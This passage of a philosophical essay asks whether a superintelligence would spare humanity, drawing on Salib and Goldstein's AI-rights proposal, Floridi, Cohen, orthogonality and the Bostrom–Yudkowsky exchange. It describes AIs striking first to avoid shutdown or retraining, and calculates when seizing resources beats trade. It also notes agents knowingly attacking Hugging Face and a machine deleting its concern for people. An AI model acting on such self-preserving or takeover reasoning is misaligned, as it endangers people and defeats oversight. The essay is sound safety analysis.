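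Hanson's argument would be stronger if AIs expected to become obsolete. Each generation might then want a rule protecting older AIs, because it would soon need that protection, and the same rule could cover people. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes enforceable contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had preferred machines whose values, and whose successors' values, people could prove in advance to be good. But an AI that could upgrade itself might be its own successor, so it would have less to fear from later generations than a worker has from old age.

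### Contracts with machines

Salib and Goldstein want the law to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Today, a company can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, so the AI has good reason to attack first, and people have good reason to stop it before it can. In their model, a player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 points and ends the game. If both attack, each gets 1,000. An honest trade gives each of them only 3 points, but they can repeat it. After 1,667 trades each has 5,001 points, more than a surprise attack would have given.

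They leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But for a sufficiently impatient agent, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An agent that traded every day would attack if it discounted the future by more than about 20% a year.

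The model also compares an endless series of trades with a single prize from seizure. But land and sunlight produce something every year, so an agent that seized them would have an endless income too. Patience then gives trade no special advantage, and the result again depends on whether w is greater than s.

A second part of their argument doesn't depend on human labour. War destroys things, so both sides can do better by dividing what there is. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib suggests letting misaligned AIs go off and collect resources of their own: "give them Jupiter, whatever." If an AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of everything, it can expect to end up with p(1 − d). It should therefore accept any peace that leaves people no more than

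1 − p(1 − d).

In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI and humanity each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, so the AI would let people keep up to 60% to avoid a war. If the AI were 99.9% sure of winning and the war would destroy only a thousandth, it would let people keep at most 0.2%.

Even an agent sure to win a conflict with people should leave them as much as they could destroy. For example, an agent that had enclosed the Sun would let light through to the Earth if people could otherwise destroy an equal amount of its power supply. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would destroy resources the AIs wanted if the AIs took over. But people confined to one planet would have trouble threatening an industry thousands of times larger than their own.

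Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal fails against a powerful enough AI. If it could defeat people with almost no effort or loss and had no use for their work, granting or refusing it rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." Hanson's argument also fails when AI is powerful enough. One agent stronger than everyone else combined does not need to respect its neighbours' laws, and a few strong agents can agree to rob the rest far more easily than millions can.

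Before then, rights and trade could keep the peace with AIs of moderate power. But they could also let such an AI spend its earnings on computers and research, and grow until it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, and would let them keep property only if they didn't use it to become more dangerous. People would have to enforce those limits while they were still strong enough.

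## Is a variety of minds valuable in itself, and would that move a superintelligence?

Trade and law protect people only while a superintelligence gains from their work or has something to fear from breaking the law. People who think a variety of minds is valuable in itself can argue for sparing human beings who are no use to anyone. But even if they are right about the value of variety, it might make no difference to what a superintelligence does.

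### Information ethics

In 1999, the year of Hughes's message, a philosopher at Oxford published a theory that gives informational structures about as much moral importance as they could have. Luciano Floridi (1999), in *Information ethics*, treats everything that exists as a packet of information, including people, paintings, stones and corpses. Each has a right to persist as it is and to develop in a way that suits its nature, although other considerations can override that right. He calls the loss of form, pattern or content "entropy" and regards it as evil. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is not the entropy of physics, which people increase simply by staying alive.)

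Floridi derives four laws: an agent ought not to cause entropy, ought to prevent it, ought to remove it, and ought to increase the quantity, quality and variety of information. He illustrates them with a boy who breaks the windscreens of abandoned cars in a dump that nobody visits. The boy hurts no one and enjoys himself enormously, yet most of us disapprove. Floridi thinks we disapprove because the boy pointlessly destroys things instead of respecting them for what they are. A superintelligence that turned the Earth into computronium would destroy far more.

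Leitl could answer that the rearranged atoms would contain more variety, and Floridi ranks the law about increasing variety highest. But Floridi praises an action without reservation only if it causes no entropy at all. He also holds that later gains can never redeem a great evil, such as killing someone or torturing a child. He would probably also object if the superintelligence scanned people's brains by force before taking them apart, because he considers a person's private information part of her and thinks that taking it without permission violates her.

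Floridi's defence has a gap, because he admits that most good actions cause some entropy and that we approve of them because they leave the world better overall. A superintelligence could claim that turning people into computronium also leaves the world better overall. To rule this out, Floridi has to treat killing people as an evil that no gain can outweigh. It's hard to see how he could get that from a theory about information in general, since breaking up an asteroid destroys structure too.

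The philosopher Philip Brey objects in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (2008) that if everything has value simply as an information object, as Floridi holds, a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi replies in *Information Ethics* (2008) that this value is minimal and easy to override, and that we should presume a thing has it until somebody shows otherwise. He had already said in 1999 that entities differ in dignity, and that those that can understand the world and deliberately improve it have the most. His examples are human beings, "full-AI robots", angels, gods and God.

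Floridi's ranking puts people above toxic waste, but it may also put a superintelligence above people. If dignity depends on how much an entity can improve the world's information, a superintelligence has far more dignity than we do. Floridi doesn't conclude that higher-ranked entities may destroy lower-ranked ones, but under his ranking the superintelligence would take priority over us in a conflict over the Earth's sunlight.

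### Why more variety is not enough

Someone could leave out the stones and the toxic waste and value only the variety of minds. The economist Martin Weitzman studied a similar problem in 1998, when he asked which species to save if we can't save them all. He imagined Noah with limited room on the ark, ranking each species by

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C.

D is the species' distinctiveness, meaning how much variety would disappear with it. U is any other value it has, ΔP is how much a place on the ark improves its chance of surviving, and C is the room it takes up.

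Suppose a superintelligence uses this rule for minds and cares only about variety, so that U is zero. It can design new minds, which will exist only if it gives them a place. A new mind that would add as much variety as a living person but use a hundredth of the resources ranks a hundred times higher. The superintelligence would then keep people only if it ran out of ideas for different minds before it ran out of resources. Even then, it would need to keep only a sample of them, as would an agent that only wanted to study people.

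This is Leitl's replacement objection, and it applies to any view on which only the total amount of variety matters. To resist it, a defender of people has to give some weight to the fact that people already exist.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Cohen was a socialist and did not mean conservatism in the party-political sense. Suppose a museum could scrape the paint off an old portrait and use the canvas for a slightly better picture. Someone who cares only about the total amount of artistic value should agree. But people can value the portrait as the particular thing it is, not only for the value it contains. They can also value it for its relation to them, as the sitter's granddaughter might. Cohen accepts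 that conservatives of this kind knowingly end up with less value.

A common objection is that this is only status quo bias. If the better picture had come first, we would be defending that one. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) answers that certain properties of a thing directly give us reason to conserve it. On this account, the portrait deserves protection because of its properties, regardless of when somebody painted it.

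Against Leitl, much depends on how strong the bias is, because Cohen did not make it absolute. Suppose an agent keeps an existing thing unless the replacement would be worth more than b times as much. If b is 2, the agent would not replace the portrait with a slightly better picture, but it would still rearrange a person if the result were worth a hundred times as much. Cohen's view would protect people best from an agent that could get nearly everything it wanted from other matter.

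*Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) explains many cases like Cohen's another way. People who want the best overall outcome can treat a thing's history as part of its value, so a perfect copy of the portrait would be worth less than the original. This suits Hughes's argument, since nobody can repeat a person's history. But counting that history only increases L, the value of the variety already present in a person, and no finite L would stop a sufficiently patient agent.

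*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) instead bases the reason to conserve on people's feelings. It hurts to lose things we are attached to, so we have a reason to favour a thing that somebody is attached to over one that nobody is. This explains why we should hesitate to demolish an old neighbourhood, but it gives much less reason to preserve humanity as a whole, because if a superintelligence killed everybody at once, nobody would be left to feel the loss.

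### People with claims of their own

Most people would find it odd to defend a person's life the way one defends a portrait. Killing her wrongs her, whatever happens to the total amount of value. John Rawls complained in 1971 that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons by letting one person's gain make up for another's loss. Tom Regan argued in 1983 that individuals have value themselves and are not just containers for valuable experiences. He compared utilitarianism to caring about what is in a cup but not about the cup, which would let you break any cup as long as you poured its contents into another.

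If he is right, Leitl's comparison between the diversity we produce and the diversity our atoms could produce does not justify killing anyone. A living person has a claim not to be taken apart, whereas the minds her atoms could form have no claim to be created, because they do not exist.

One objection is that this gives too much weight to who came first. Suppose the agent could take one person apart to create a trillion minds, each with a long and happy life. If it refuses, it gives up an enormous amount of happiness for the sake of one person. A defender of claims can reply that nobody is wronged by never existing, just as a couple who decide against having another child do not wrong that child. It may be good to create happy lives, but not by killing someone already alive. Many people would accept killing one person to save a million, but in that case the million already exist and have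 claims too.

I think this reply is convincing, but it doesn't depend on diversity. Each of us would have just as strong a claim to life if all eight billion of us were clones with identical opinions. Uniqueness matters only because a replacement for a person, however interesting, would not be that person.

### From knowing to caring

In December 1998, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list about whether a superintelligence would respect such claims, if people do have them. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew what objective morality was. On 4 December Bostrom answered that we know some of it, since probably everyone on the list knew that it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He also thought it would be right to wait a year if the delay would greatly improve everybody's chances of surviving.

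Bostrom also doubted that intelligence makes a mind good. He granted, in a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December, that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but whether it would act accordingly was a different question, since some intelligent people are wicked. He therefore wanted designers to build in strong moral drives and link them to a morality that placed great value on human survival.

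Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer", and asked what would happen if the designers defined "human" too rigidly. Such a machine might keep people alive for billions of years, screaming, and forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers rather than one that followed a particular set of answers.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out what we mean by our moral terms and how we intend to apply them in particular cases. Its designers would have to choose a moral system that valued human survival and give the machine a strong desire to follow it. They could add safeguards, such as a clause that let human beings or their descendants overrule other rules democratically. Bostrom called sparing people a "moral insurance policy", because the universe has plenty of resources and the loss would be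 terrible if human life turned out to have great moral value.

This answers the worry about rigid definitions well only if the machine's goal is already to do what we meant. If its designers gave it a crude goal before it was clever enough to understand them, it might later understand their mistake fully and have no reason to correct it. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, thought that a superintelligence could easily surpass us in moral thinking, but that its designers would have to give it its original motives.

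### Could it be brilliant and indifferent?

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom supports the orthogonality thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If Hume was right, a machine that knew it was wrong to kill people would refrain only if it also wanted to avoid doing wrong. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because a machine could have desires strong enough to override any moral beliefs that motivated it, or it might have a mind so alien that nothing in it worked like a human belief or desire.

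Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man might still be superb at planning, and could arrange to have all his operations on Tuesdays. Bostrom's thesis is about that kind of skill, so he doesn't have to decide whether the preference is irrational.

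*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AIs will come to agree about them. But it also points out that moral laws, unlike physical laws, can be broken, so a machine might know them and break them. Its obedience might not help us either. If the moral truth were that the world should contain as much variety as possible, a perfectly moral superintelligence would take us apart. In 1999, Yudkowsky was prepared to accept such a moral conclusion.

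A machine might also acquire ethics through the way it acquires its goal. Programmers probably can't write out a goal as complicated as human welfare, so the machine would have to learn it, and working out what its goals are is a little like working out what they should be. This is promising if the designers set the machine to learn what is right, but it would apply the same intelligence to learning what customers will pay for if they set it to do that instead.

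*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That may be a fair criticism of predictions about machines that learn from people. But Bostrom's thesis is only that a highly intelligent machine could have a goal like making paperclips, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly criticizes people for moving from that possibility to the claim that hostile AI is likely.

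Today's language models provide some evidence. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests language models on decisions from science fiction, treats the models' understanding of ethics and human intentions as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a model whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up cancer research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

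These answers show that a machine can understand morality, which Bostrom expected in 1998. They are weaker evidence that it will act on what it understands. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that the attack was unethical and took part anyway. Developers also train models to give answers like the one about tumours, so a good answer may reflect that training more than any general tendency of intelligent minds.

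### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They think this premise requires general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on one's goals. They think the second premise, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes meaning between the premises, and they argue that at least one premise is false if it doesn't change.

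A defender of the argument can use the broader sense throughout. A superintelligence might be able to ask whether counting sand is worthwhile, but it would need a standard to answer by. Nothing is more worthwhile by the standard of its own final goal, and it would have the usual instrumental reason to keep that goal. Human beings can also understand a standard without adopting it, as when a scholar masters a religion's dietary laws but does not follow them.

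So the charge of ambiguity succeeds only if reflecting on a goal tends to change it. That was already in dispute between those who think moral knowledge motivates and those who don't. Müller and Cannon do accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### A mind that never gets bored

Even a superintelligence with mostly human values might not care about variety. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks boredom, our dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. To us, that future would be almost worthless. If he is right, a taste for novelty is a separate value that a mind can lack even if it shares most of our others.

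One might reply that any intelligent agent needs novelty in order to learn. But an agent that explores only to find the best option can stop once it has found a good one. Suppose a machine has T turns and a vast number of possible activities, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. It tries n of them once each, then repeats the best for the rest of its turns. On average, the best of n such activities is worth n/(n + 1), so the machine can expect a total of

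n/2 + (T − n) × n/(n + 1).

This is highest when n is about √(2T). With a million turns, the machine should try about 1,400 activities, which takes 0.14% of its time. With a trillion turns, it should try about 1.4 million, which takes 0.00014%. The share of its time it should spend on new activities therefore shrinks as its expected lifetime grows.

A machine in a changing world would have to keep exploring, and one whose goal was to prove new theorems could not just repeat an old proof. But these machines would value novelty only as a means to their goals.

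### What the builders would have to choose

Our reasons for preserving minds therefore do not automatically become a superintelligence's reasons. If knowing what is right is enough to motivate action, the machine will act on whatever the moral truth is, and people are safe only if that truth protects them. If its goal happens to require human minds, it will keep as many as it needs for as long as it needs them. If neither is the case, somebody has to build it to care about them.

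The builders would then have to decide what it should care about. Telling it to maximise the variety of minds would produce the machine Leitl described, and telling it to keep every human alive would risk the endless torment Yudkowsky described. Making it care about what people want would avoid both outcomes better, and Bostrom's clause about democratic decisions was a step towards that. But a superintelligence could probably persuade people to vote for almost anything, so it would also have to care about how they reached their decisions.

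That concern would also have to last. Bostrom mentions that an agent may simplify its final goals if storing or processing part of them takes more resources than that part is worth. A machine working near another star might expect never to affect a human being again, so it could delete its concern for people to free memory.
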